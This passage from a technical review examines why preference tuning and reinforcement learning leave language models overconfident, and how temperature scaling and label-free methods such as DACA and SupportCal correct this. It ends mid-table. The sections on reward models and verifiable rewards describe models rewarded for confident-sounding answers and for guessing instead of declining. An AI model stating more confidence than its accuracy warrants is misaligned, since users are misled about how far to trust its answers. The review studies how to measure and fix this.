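Both of these rewards rise with the reference probability, so neither changes which option is most probable. They can explain overconfidence but not the changes in accuracy and chosen answers that tuning also brings. Those changes require a reward that depends on something else, such as knowledge that the reference model's probabilities don't reflect, or a bias towards certain option letters.

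### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, in which the tuned model favors a response more strongly than people do. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a collapsed model gives that response more than 70% of the two responses' combined probability. They hypothesize that training on such pairs teaches the model to put most of its probability on one response, and that it then does the same with the answer letters A to D, whether or not its choice is right.

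Preference tuning can make a model favor a response more strongly than people do, even when the reward model is accurate. Suppose people prefer one response to another 70% of the time. If a reward model reproduces this 70:30 split exactly, the two rewards differ by $\log(7/3)$. If the reference model also gives the two responses equal probability, optimal tuning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ changes their odds from 1 to $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the preferred response gets 70% of the pair's probability, which matches the split. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gets over 99.9%. Xiao and colleagues (2024) likewise report that at $\beta = 0.1$, any preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%.

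DPO aims for the same optimum, but limited data can push it further. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{p(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{p(y_l)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. If 70 of 100 people prefer $y_w$ and the dataset includes all of their judgements, the loss has a minimum at a finite gap. If the dataset has only one judgement for the pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only early stopping or the influence of other examples limits it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* separates these two sources of concentration. More data can reduce the part that comes from estimation, under suitable conditions, but the part that comes from the objective can remain.

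The earlier paper by Xiao and colleagues used "preference collapse" more narrowly, for imbalances that tuning inherits from the reference model. Even at $\beta = 1$, the tuned odds are the reference odds multiplied by the odds of human preference. A reference split of 80:20 and a human split of 70:30 give about 90:10. If the reference model gives one response almost no probability, a reward of ordinary size barely changes that. When the researchers sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

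They suspect that length explains many of these extreme splits, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and falls quickly as the response gets longer. If so, this kind of collapse has no direct counterpart in lettered questions, where every option is a single token.

That the habit carries over to option letters is mostly an assumption. Xiao and colleagues (2025) support it by showing that four models trained with RLHF or DPO are overconfident on multiple-choice questions. But they selected the models for poor calibration, and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because it was reasonably well calibrated. The hypothesis also predicts that the models that overshoot most on pairs of responses are the most overconfident on letters, and they don't test this.

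The paper also reports the share of response pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. This share doesn't reflect how much higher the probability is, so it can't reveal an overshoot. Still, the results don't suggest a close link between this share and overconfidence. It is between 71% and 75% for three of the models but only 23% for Vicuna-7B, yet all four are overconfident on answer letters. Further training on exam questions made all four much better calibrated but hardly changed the share. That training minimised log loss on the correct letters, so it could have improved calibration whatever had caused the overconfidence.

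The theory is also incomplete, because the formula for the optimum applies only to prompts for which training provides a reward. If the preference data contain no lettered questions, the formula gives no prediction for them, and the model's confidence on them depends on how the network generalises. Overconfidence could plausibly spread to these questions, since He and colleagues found that supervised training on one lettered task made a model overconfident on another. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same preference pairs with different values of $\beta$, then measure the overshoot on new pairs and the confidence on exam questions.

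### Reward models and stated confidence

A reward model might also favour responses that sound confident. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with RewardBench, a set of prompts each with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response, using random integers from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low, and compared the reward scores. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model for RLHF, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which can also score responses because a DPO model's probabilities imply a reward for each one.

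| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen scores above rejected, no confidence line | 92% | 75% |
| High confidence scores above low, same chosen response | 97% | 60% |
| High confidence scores above low, same rejected response | 87% | 59% |
| Rejected with high confidence scores above chosen with low | 59% | 36% |

The third row is the clearest evidence of a bias, because a sensible judge would give a bad response a lower score for expressing high confidence. ArmoRM gave it a higher score in 87% of cases. Swapping the confidence lines reversed ArmoRM's usual ranking of chosen and rejected responses in most pairs. The effect was much weaker in the DPO model.

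Leng and colleagues then made two changes to PPO, the RLHF algorithm. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to score chosen responses higher with high confidence and rejected responses higher with low confidence. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the remaining response as $\hat r$, and computes the reward as

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

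where $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence therefore increases the reward of a response that scores above average and reduces the reward of one that scores below it.

They tested Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on six datasets, including grade-school mathematics, science questions and TruthfulQA, with and without written reasoning. Averaging the twelve published ECE values for each version gives these figures:

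| Model | Before RLHF (SFT) | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.387 | 0.355 | 0.315 | 0.271 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.299 | 0.324 |

PPO-C had lower error than ordinary PPO in all 24 tests, and PPO-M did in 23, but the errors remained large. This may be partly because the extra term in PPO-C is linear in $s$, so it is largest when the model states either full confidence or none. Unlike a proper scoring rule, it gives the model no incentive to state 70% confidence when it has a 70% chance of being right.

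Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration relative to SFT, but their own numbers don't fit this claim so well. For Llama3-8B, ECE fell in nine of the twelve tests, and for Mistral-7B the average didn't change. Better accuracy explains at least part of the drop. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was accuracy plus ECE, which rose slightly from about 98% to nearly 100%. So PPO can raise stated confidence and lower ECE at the same time.

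These results concern the model's written confidence and don't automatically transfer to its answer probabilities. A bonus for the line "Confidence: 9" makes the token "9" more likely after "Confidence:". If the bonus is the same whether the answer is A, B, C or D, it cancels in the formula for the optimum and leaves the ratios between the letters' probabilities unchanged. The letter probabilities would sharpen only if the bonus were larger for options the model already favours, or if learning to state high confidence affected them through weights that the two tasks share. Leng and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

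### Rewards for verifiable answers

Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), mostly on mathematics and code. The reward comes from a program rather than from human preferences. The program compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs the code, and usually gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes bias in a learned reward to the people who gave the feedback, and bias in a verifiable reward to a wrongly specified check. But even a perfect check can produce overconfidence, because the reward is the same kind as in the illustration with correct answers.

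*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that this reward ignores how confident or consistent the model is. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) says that it also encourages guessing. A wrong answer scores no lower than an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected reward. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that after this training, models often attempt far more questions instead of declining them.

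The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight responses are right, each right one gets a value of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. In the standard version, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) explains, every token in a response gets the same value, so training on a right response raises the probability of both its reasoning and its final answer. The values are all zero only when all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong.

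Without a term that rewards entropy, the training objective requires an optimal model to put all of its probability on correct responses. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) claims that the model must put all of it on a single correct response, but a model that splits its probability evenly between two correct solutions also earns the maximum reward. On a training question with one right answer, an optimal model is completely confident and always right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The calibration error appears on new questions. Ma and colleagues attribute it to the smoothness of the network, because a question that resembles a training question gets similar confidence even if its answer is different.

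In one test of this effect, Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO on mathematical problems and evaluated on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. A version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Most of the final overconfidence was therefore present before the experiment, because Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training.

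These figures are also hard to compare with answer probabilities. The paper defines one measure of confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, but for a 1,000-token solution to score 0.88, the average token probability would have to be about 0.9999. The figures therefore more likely describe stated confidence or an average over tokens. Neither is the same as the probability a model assigns to an answer letter immediately after the question. If the model always reasons before answering, this kind of training affects that probability only indirectly.

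One remedy, RLCR, adds calibration to the reward. The model states a confidence after its answer, and the reward includes a Brier score, so the model does best on average by stating its true probability of being right. In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR reduced overconfidence but left the model less accurate than GRPO alone. They attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If an overconfident model is more often right when it is more confident, making its more confident responses more likely raises both its accuracy and its average confidence. Their own method rewards the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. Averaged over five mathematical benchmarks, it cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched GRPO's accuracy.

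## Whether one temperature restores calibration

The claim that a single temperature can repair a tuned model's calibration goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, who recalibrated their RLHF model with a temperature of 2.5. Their evidence is one paragraph and one figure about a research model tuned to be helpful and harmless. They had expected the model to be poorly calibrated before this adjustment, because reinforcement learning pushes a model's predictions towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward.

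The same temperature worked on all three evaluations, which is the strongest part of this result. If tuning only sharpened a model that was calibrated on each evaluation, one temperature should correct all three. Fitting a separate temperature to each would have given much weaker evidence for that explanation.

The evidence is still thin, because the figure covers one training recipe and the discussion of it gives no ECE before or after the correction. Kadavath and colleagues warned about more intensive reinforcement learning, so they concluded only that "good calibration can survive some forms of finetuning". Later studies tested newer models, mostly with temperatures fitted to each dataset.

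### Fitting a temperature on labelled questions

Researchers usually fit a temperature by minimising the average log loss on held-out questions,

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_{i,j}/T}},$$

where $z_{i,j}$ is the logit of option $j$ on question $i$ and $y_i$ is the right option. As a function of $1/T$, this loss is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

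A few very confident mistakes can push the fitted temperature up. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.001, that question adds 6.9 to the total loss, while lowering the probability of a right answer from 0.99 to 0.90 adds only about 0.1. Flattening all of an overconfident model's probabilities can therefore reduce the total loss.

The alternative is to pick the temperature with the lowest ECE, as Xiao and colleagues do. This directly improves the number the paper reports. But ECE jumps whenever answers move between bins, which makes the search harder, and it can be low just because errors within a bin cancel.

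The two criteria can give different temperatures. The table compares them for the earlier example of a model that answers 70% of two-option questions correctly whether its confidence is 0.95 or 0.75.

| Choice of temperature | Temperature | Confidence, first half | Confidence, second half | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.776 |
| Lowest log loss | 2.8 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.624 |
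| Lowest ECE | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.627 |

Minimising ECE calibrates the first half exactly and leaves the second half 12 points underconfident. Minimising log loss leaves a smaller error in each direction. The two results differ little compared with how much both improve calibration. With few labelled questions, log loss is the safer choice because chance differences between bins affect it less.

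### Fitting and testing on the same exam

One temperature often works very well when the fitting and test questions come from the same exam. The best recent evidence is a 2026 study by Luo and colleagues, which compared pretrained and tuned models layer by layer. They used temperatures fitted with labels as a benchmark for their own label-free method. They fitted each temperature on 30% of the questions (about 4,200 for MMLU), tested it on the other 70% (about 9,800), and averaged three runs. They also used MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. The table gives the ECE as a percentage.

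| Tuned model | MMLU, before → after | MedMCQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 → 1.5 | 16.9 → 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7 → 2.3 | 26.9 → 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 → 5.2 | 37.1 → 6.9 |

With 9,800 test questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of around 1%, so the rescaled Llama model's ECE on MMLU is close to what perfect calibration would produce. The wording of the prompt made little difference. Across four versions of the instructions, Llama's ECE on MMLU was between 10.2% and 13.3% before scaling and between 1.4% and 1.9% after.

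The remaining error of 5.2% for Gemma 3 27B is too large to be chance. In its worst bin on MMLU, confidence and accuracy still differed by 18 points after scaling, down from 58. This gap varied by about nine points between runs, so the bin probably held few answers. Still, one temperature seems only to approximate the correction Gemma's probabilities need.

These results support the claim that fitting one temperature to an exam can calibrate a tuned model on that exam. They do not test Kadavath and colleagues' stronger result, because Luo and colleagues fitted a new temperature for each exam and did not report the values.

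All three models were more overconfident on the medical questions, but those questions may not have needed a higher temperature. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.95 on easy two-option questions and 0.75 on harder ones. Sharpening its probabilities by a power of 2.5 raises these confidences to 0.999 and 0.94. The model is then overconfident by 5 points on the easy questions and 19 on the hard ones, yet a temperature of 2.5 corrects both. To find out whether two exams need different temperatures, researchers have to compare the fitted temperatures or apply one exam's temperature to the other.

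### Mixed exams and a new exam

Xiao and colleagues had less success with temperature scaling. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, chosen for their poor calibration: Vicuna-7B, DPO versions of Mistral-7B and Olmo 2, and Tulu, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned by the Allen Institute for AI. Their main test set had 2,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and the elementary science set OpenBookQA. They also tested the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, without further fitting. The table gives the tuned models' top-answer ECE before any correction, after temperature scaling, and after a fine-tuning method that Xiao and colleagues propose.

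| Model | Mixed exams: tuned | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC: tuned | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On the mixed exams, temperature scaling left errors of 0.060 to 0.113, several times larger than those Luo and colleagues found for Llama and Qwen. The choice of poorly calibrated models does not explain the difference well. Before scaling, Qwen2.5 14B was about as badly calibrated on MMLU as these four models, and Gemma 3 27B was worse, but one temperature reduced their errors to 0.023 and 0.052, respectively.

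The mixture of exams is a more plausible cause. If medical questions need a higher temperature than elementary science questions, a single temperature fitted to both leaves the model overconfident on the medical questions and underconfident on the science questions. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a temperature to each exam separately. Xiao and colleagues do not break their results down by exam, so their data cannot confirm this explanation. The two studies also used different models, and some may have probabilities that no single temperature can calibrate.

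The results for ARC-Challenge are less reliable than they look. Temperature scaling failed most strikingly on Olmo 2, where it reduced ECE only from 0.133 to 0.116. Xiao and colleagues argue from this case that temperature scaling overfits to the questions used for fitting. But when their appendix repeats the comparison with 14 bins instead of ten, ECE falls from 0.091 to 0.027. The number of bins should not matter this much, because if a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, however many bins there are. Something else probably differed between the two calculations.

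The evidence that one temperature fails to restore calibration is stronger for Mistral-7B. Scaling reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) on ARC-Challenge from 0.132 to 0.099 with ten bins and from 0.135 to 0.109 with 14. Scaling may have made the model underconfident on ARC, because its error before scaling was only 13 points there, compared with 20 on the mixed exams. ECE alone cannot confirm this, because it does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

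### Fine-tuning instead of rescaling

The fine-tuning method in the table, which Xiao and colleagues call calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the tuned model further on 3,000 questions from the three mixed exams. It uses log loss on the correct letter, the same type of loss as pretraining. CFT had a lower top-answer error than temperature scaling for all four models on the mixed exams and for two of the four on ARC-Challenge. It also raised accuracy on the mixed exams by one to four points, which temperature scaling cannot do.

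CFT did worse than temperature scaling on the letter-by-letter classwise ECE. On the mixed exams, the classwise error was between 0.034 and 0.049 after temperature scaling and between 0.058 and 0.080 after CFT. With 14 bins, the difference was much smaller, and temperature scaling had the lower error for three of the four models.

The reliability diagrams for Tulu help explain the difference. After CFT, the errors vary by answer letter, and Xiao and colleagues note that they cancel when all the letters are combined in one diagram. The top-answer results therefore make CFT look closer to fully restoring calibration than it is.

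A second version, regularised CFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This greatly raised accuracy on the mixed exams, for example from 62% to 83% for Tulu. On ARC-Challenge, Tulu gained only two points, so most of what it learned was probably specific to the three exams. To limit overconfidence, this version sorts the answers into bins by confidence and adds a penalty to the loss that pulls the top option's probability towards the accuracy in its bin.

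Giving this penalty too much weight can make a model better calibrated but much less accurate. At a weight of 1, Tulu had an ECE of 0.090 and an accuracy of 83%. At 1.8, the ECE fell to 0.018 and accuracy fell to 44%. When the model was trained on the penalty alone, the ECE was almost zero, but accuracy was about 25%, no better than guessing.

Xiao and colleagues interpret these results with a theory of two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. A model below this threshold is in the "calibratable" regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it is in the non-calibratable regime and must lose some accuracy to become calibrated. They place the four tuned models in the calibratable regime because CFT improved their calibration without making them less accurate. They place the models after regularised CFT in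 the non-calibratable regime.

For top-answer calibration, the threshold does not follow from the definition. A model that answers more than 25% of four-option questions correctly could keep all its answers and reach an ECE of zero by giving each one a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Two of the theory's theorems allow arbitrary probabilities, and under that assumption every such model is calibratable in this sense. A real threshold would have to come from limits on what a particular network can learn, and Xiao and colleagues leave open where it lies for real networks.

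CFT's advantage over temperature scaling is also weak evidence about what preference tuning did. CFT updates the model's weights using 3,000 questions with known answers, so it can correct errors that the pretrained model already had.

### Using a temperature on another dataset

If tuning only sharpened a model that was calibrated everywhere, a temperature fitted on one dataset should also work on others. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with written answers. It measures confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer, which differs from the probability of a lettered option. The tests used four sets of factual questions and, for comparison with other methods, MMLU. The table gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling, with a separate temperature for each dataset.

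| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 → 0.023 | 0.341 → 0.090 | 0.212 → 0.029 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 → 0.046 | 0.556 → 0.130 | 0.440 → 0.074 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 → 0.093 | 0.449 → 0.074 | 0.364 → 0.067 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 → 0.091 | 0.601 → 0.097 | 0.446 → 0.059 |
| MMLU | 0.107 → 0.031 | 0.257 → 0.226 | 0.247 → 0.171 |

On the four datasets with written answers, scaling removed most of the error in every case. Tan and colleagues then applied the temperature fitted on each of these datasets to the other three. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an ECE that was on average 0.089 higher than with a temperature fitted on the same dataset. The largest increase for any of the three models was 0.216. Tan and colleagues attribute these increases to differences in accuracy between the datasets, since the fitted temperature depends on how often the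 model is right.

This is good evidence against a universal temperature for this measure of confidence. It does not show that tuning sharpened the model by different amounts on different datasets, because the pretrained model may already have needed different temperatures. Another result from the same study suggests that it did. When the pretrained Llama assigned probabilities to the tuned model's answers, the ECE was 0.031 on TriviaQA but 0.246 on Natural Questions, and Qwen and Olmo showed the same contrast. Because the tuned models wrote the answers, these figures do not directly test the pretrained models' calibration, but they make it unlikely that tuning caused all of the difference between datasets.

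On the MMLU test, Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.226 with a temperature fitted using labels. The ECE was only 0.070 with a label-free method, which fits the temperature to the pretrained model's probabilities. This is surprising because the temperature fitted with labels has the lowest log loss that any temperature can reach on the questions used for fitting.

The data used to fit the labelled temperature may partly explain this result. Tan and colleagues fitted it on a training split of 98,843 questions. MMLU itself has fewer than 16,000 questions, 14,042 of them in the test set, so nearly all of the fitting questions must come from the auxiliary training set distributed with MMLU, which collects questions from other exams. If Qwen is right more often on those exams than on MMLU, its high confidence there is better justified, and the fitted temperature will be too low for MMLU. The model would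 then stay overconfident on the test set, as observed.

This cannot be the full explanation, because the label-free method used questions from the same split. But that method fits its temperature by comparing two sets of probabilities, without using the answer key, so the model's accuracy on the fitting questions has less effect on the temperature.

The labelled and label-free methods probably also started from different measures of confidence. One may have used the average probability over all tokens in the response, and the other the probability of the answer letter alone. For Llama on MMLU, the labelled temperature gave an ECE of 0.031 and a Brier score of 0.202, while the label-free one gave 0.047 and 0.180. If both temperatures had rescaled the same probabilities to nearly calibrated values, the resulting confidences and Brier scores would be almost identical.

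The 0.226 figure is weak evidence that no single temperature can calibrate Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU. In Luo and colleagues' test, a temperature fitted on MMLU's own questions worked well for the 14B version. A fair test of the 7B model would fit the temperature on a random part of the MMLU test set and use the probabilities of the four answer letters throughout.

### Temperatures that vary by task or token

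Two methods from 2024 use a second network to predict temperatures from the tuned model's hidden states, the internal vectors it uses to compute its logits.

*Thermometer*, by Shen, Das and colleagues, predicts one temperature for each task. It uses a small network that takes the language model's hidden states for a question as input and outputs a temperature. The network is trained on labelled questions from several tasks to minimise the log loss of the rescaled probabilities. A new task needs only unlabelled questions. The network predicts a temperature for each one, and the task's temperature is their average.

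*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, by Xie, Chen and colleagues, predicts a new temperature for every token. The method adds a small network to the tuned model and trains only that network, using requests paired with good responses. The loss is lower when the model's most likely token has a high probability and matches the example response, but if the token is wrong, the loss is lower for a flatter distribution. The added network therefore learns to raise the temperature where the model tends to make mistakes.

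An improvement from either method would not by itself show that tuning sharpened some inputs more than others. Suppose a tuned model has a confidence of 0.95 on every two-option question, and is right on 95% of history questions and 65% of law questions. With equal numbers of each, a single temperature of 2.1 lowers every confidence to 0.80, which matches the overall accuracy. The ECE on the combined questions is then zero, and the Brier score is 0.160. A network that sets the temperature by subject could use 1 for history and 4.8 for law. The ECE would still be zero, but the Brier score would fall to 0.138.

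At least two things could explain why the two temperatures are clearly better. The pretrained model might have had a confidence of 0.95 on history and 0.65 on law, and tuning might have sharpened only its predictions on law. Or the pretrained model might already have been overconfident about law, and tuning changed nothing. In both cases, the second network would learn the same two temperatures from the answer keys.

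In this example, the tuned model gives every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Using separate temperatures for history and law raises the AUROC. The second network tells the two subjects apart using the hidden states, so it adds information that the answer probabilities don't contain.

To learn whether tuning sharpened the model's probabilities more on some questions than on others, researchers would have to fit the varying temperatures to the pretrained model's probabilities instead of the answer key. If the fitted temperatures were nearly the same for history and law, uneven sharpening could not explain the difference in accuracy between the two subjects.

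*A Study on the Calibration of In-Context Learning* (2023) examined models that learn a task from solved examples in the prompt, and found that standard recalibration methods such as temperature scaling were of limited help. Solved examples can themselves change a model's calibration, so a temperature fitted with one prompt may be wrong for another, even if the questions are the same.

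## Questions on which the pretrained and tuned models choose different answers

Changing the temperature never changes which option a model ranks first, so if the pretrained and tuned models choose different answers to even one question, tuning is not exact sharpening. Counting these disagreements tests the sharpening claim more directly than fitting a temperature because it requires no answer key.

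Pretrained and tuned models often choose different answers. Linhan Luo and colleagues measured how often while developing SupportCal, their method for calibrating tuned models without labelled questions. The median disagreement rate across their model pairs was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Two models that picked letters at random would disagree on 75% of four-option questions and 80% of MathQA's five-option questions. The median rate on MathQA is therefore more than half the rate for random guessing.

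### What a changed answer can mean

When the two versions disagree, tuning may have changed an answer to which the pretrained model gave high probability. The pretrained model may also have given its top answers nearly equal probability or handled the prompt badly, or the model may have learned something from tuning. Each version's accuracy on the disagreement questions would help to separate these cases, but *SupportCal* doesn't report it. Dividing the overall change in accuracy by the disagreement rate gives only the difference between the two accuracies. With a rate of 28.9%, an overall gain of 3 points means that the tuned version is about 10 points more accurate on those questions. It might be right on 50% of them and the pretrained version on 40%, or the figures might be 20% and 10%. In the first case, one of the two versions is right on 90% of the questions, and in the second, on only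 30%.

Accuracy can stay almost the same even when many answers change. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with their written reasoning switched on and off, on prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. For the 14-billion-parameter model, switching it on turned 4.8% of the prompts from fail to pass and 5.4% from pass to fail, a net loss of 0.6 percentage points. Both modes used the same weights, so the comparison shows only that many individual changes can leave a small net change, not that this happens between pretrained and tuned models.

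Skills gained in tuning can't explain every disagreement between the pretrained and tuned models, because tuning doesn't always help. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that pretrained models outperformed their tuned versions in most categories of a medical benchmark covering topics such as dosage and diagnosis.

The pretrained model may well answer poorly on MathQA, where a model that replies with a letter has to solve a word problem without writing out any steps. In Linhan Luo and colleagues' tests, the tuned Gemma 3 12B has an ECE of 37.0% on MathQA. If it is overconfident throughout, its accuracy can't exceed 100% minus its ECE, or 63%. When both versions are partly guessing, they will often choose different answers.

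The prompt can also create or remove a disagreement. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) gave pretrained and tuned models from three families a false statement that contradicted their training. When the statement was terse, the tuned models were much less likely than the pretrained ones to adopt it. When it came in a coherent passage with apparent evidence, the gap nearly disappeared, and both versions followed the passage 88% to 100% of the time. Exam questions contain no planted falsehoods, but their wording could similarly affect whether the models disagree. As a control, researchers could count how often a pretrained model changes its answer when they reword the instructions or add solved examples. Only disagreement between the pretrained and tuned models above that rate would be evidence of tuning's effect.

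### Fitting a temperature to the pretrained model

Disagreement questions first attracted attention as an obstacle to calibration. In 2025, Beier Luo and colleagues proposed disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), which uses the pretrained model in place of an answer key. Both versions answer the same unlabelled questions. For each question, this gives the pretrained probabilities $p_i$ and the tuned logits $z_i$, which become probabilities $q_i(T)$ at temperature $T$. The simplest approach is to choose the temperature that minimises the average KL divergence over all questions,

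$$\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i(T)}.$$

To see what disagreement does to this fit, write $\beta = 1/T$. The slope of the divergence with respect to $\beta$ is

$$\sum_i q_i(T)\,z_i - \sum_i p_i\,z_i.$$

At the best temperature, the tuned model's logits have the same average whether they are weighted by its rescaled probabilities or by the pretrained model's. When the two models choose different answers, the pretrained model puts much of its probability on options with low tuned logits, so the average weighted by its probabilities is low. The rescaled probabilities can give an equally low average only if they are closer to an even split, which requires a high temperature.

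Beier Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat on two MMLU subjects, computer security and college chemistry. When they used only questions on which the pretrained and tuned models chose different answers, the temperature kept rising during training. Fitting it to all questions left the tuned model underconfident. DACA avoids this by setting the loss to zero on questions where the models disagree, so that only the questions where they agree determine the temperature.

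DACA often works as well as fitting a temperature to labelled data. On MedMCQA, it reduced the ECE of the tuned Llama 3 70B from 19.8% to 3.5%, compared with 3.6% using labels. On MMLU, Beier Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects and averaged the results. For Gemma 3 12B, the mean ECE fell from 23.7% to 8.6% with DACA and to 9.7% with labels. Each subject has about 250 test questions on average, so chance alone accounts for several points of the remaining error.

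They also tested versions of Tulu from successive training stages. On MedMCQA, the ECE rose from 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning to 25.1% after DPO, then barely changed, to 25.2%, after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DACA reduced the ECE of all three versions to between 4.6% and 6.0%.

Leaving out disagreements can cause miscalibration that ECE does not show. Beier Luo and colleagues treat the pretrained model's confidence as a good guide to accuracy where the versions agree, but agreement is a sign that an answer is right. Imagine a calibrated pretrained model that answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.60 and gets 60 right. The tuned version gives the same answer to 70 of them, and 50 of these shared answers are right. On the other 30 questions, the pretrained model is right 10 times and the tuned one 13 times. DACA lowers the tuned model's confidence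 to 0.60 on the shared answers, although 71% of them are right. If its confidence on the changed answers is also 0.60, the model is overconfident about them, because only 43% are right. The ECE is still only 0.03, because all 100 answers fall into the same bin and 63 of them are right.

### Giving disagreements a partial weight

Linhan Luo and colleagues tested whether DACA discards too much by gradually putting disagreement questions back into the fit. On both MedMCQA and MathQA, the average ECE fell until roughly 40% to 60% of the disagreements were included, then rose. Since disagreements tend to raise the fitted temperature, DACA's temperatures were probably too low for many of these models.

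SupportCal keeps every question but gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w = \frac{p_{\text{tuned choice}}}{\max_k p_k} \times c.$$

The fraction is calculated from the pretrained probabilities. It is close to 1 when the pretrained model gave the two answers almost equal probability, and close to 0 when it strongly favoured the answer that tuning replaced. The factor $c$ is the average of the same fraction over one to four other pretrained models of similar size, chosen as the combination that gives the tuned answers the most support overall. Questions on which the pretrained and tuned models agree keep a weight of 1, and the temperature again minimises the KL divergence from the model's own pretrained version.

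Whether this fit has a finite solution depends on the slope at $\beta = 0$, where the temperature is infinite and every option has the same probability. There, the slope for one question is minus its margin,

$$m = \sum_i p_i z_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i z_i,$$

where $K$ is the number of options. The loss is convex in $\beta$. If the weighted average of the margins is positive, the loss falls as $\beta$ moves away from zero, so the best temperature is finite. If the average is zero or negative, no finite temperature is best.

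The table applies this to three invented questions. The tuned model gives the options logits of (4, 1, 0, −1) on all three, so it chooses A with a confidence of 0.93. The weights use assumed values of $c$, 0.8 for the near-tie and 0.3 for the firm disagreement.

| Question | Pretrained probabilities | Average tuned logit | Margin | SupportCal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
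| Near-tie | 0.38, 0.42, 0.12, 0.08 | 1.86 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Firm disagreement | 0.05, 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.02 |

DACA would use only the agreement question, which gives a temperature of 3.1 and a confidence of 0.54. Using all three questions at full weight gives 6.0 and 0.39, and SupportCal's weights give 3.6 and 0.49. The firm disagreement has a negative margin, so on its own it would push the temperature to infinity. The near-tie is also a disagreement, but its margin is positive and its best temperature is finite.

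Linhan Luo and colleagues tested the method on 12 tuned models with MedMCQA. The table gives the ECE in percent for six of them and the mean for all 12, with two additional pretrained models used for $c$.

| Tuned model | No correction | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
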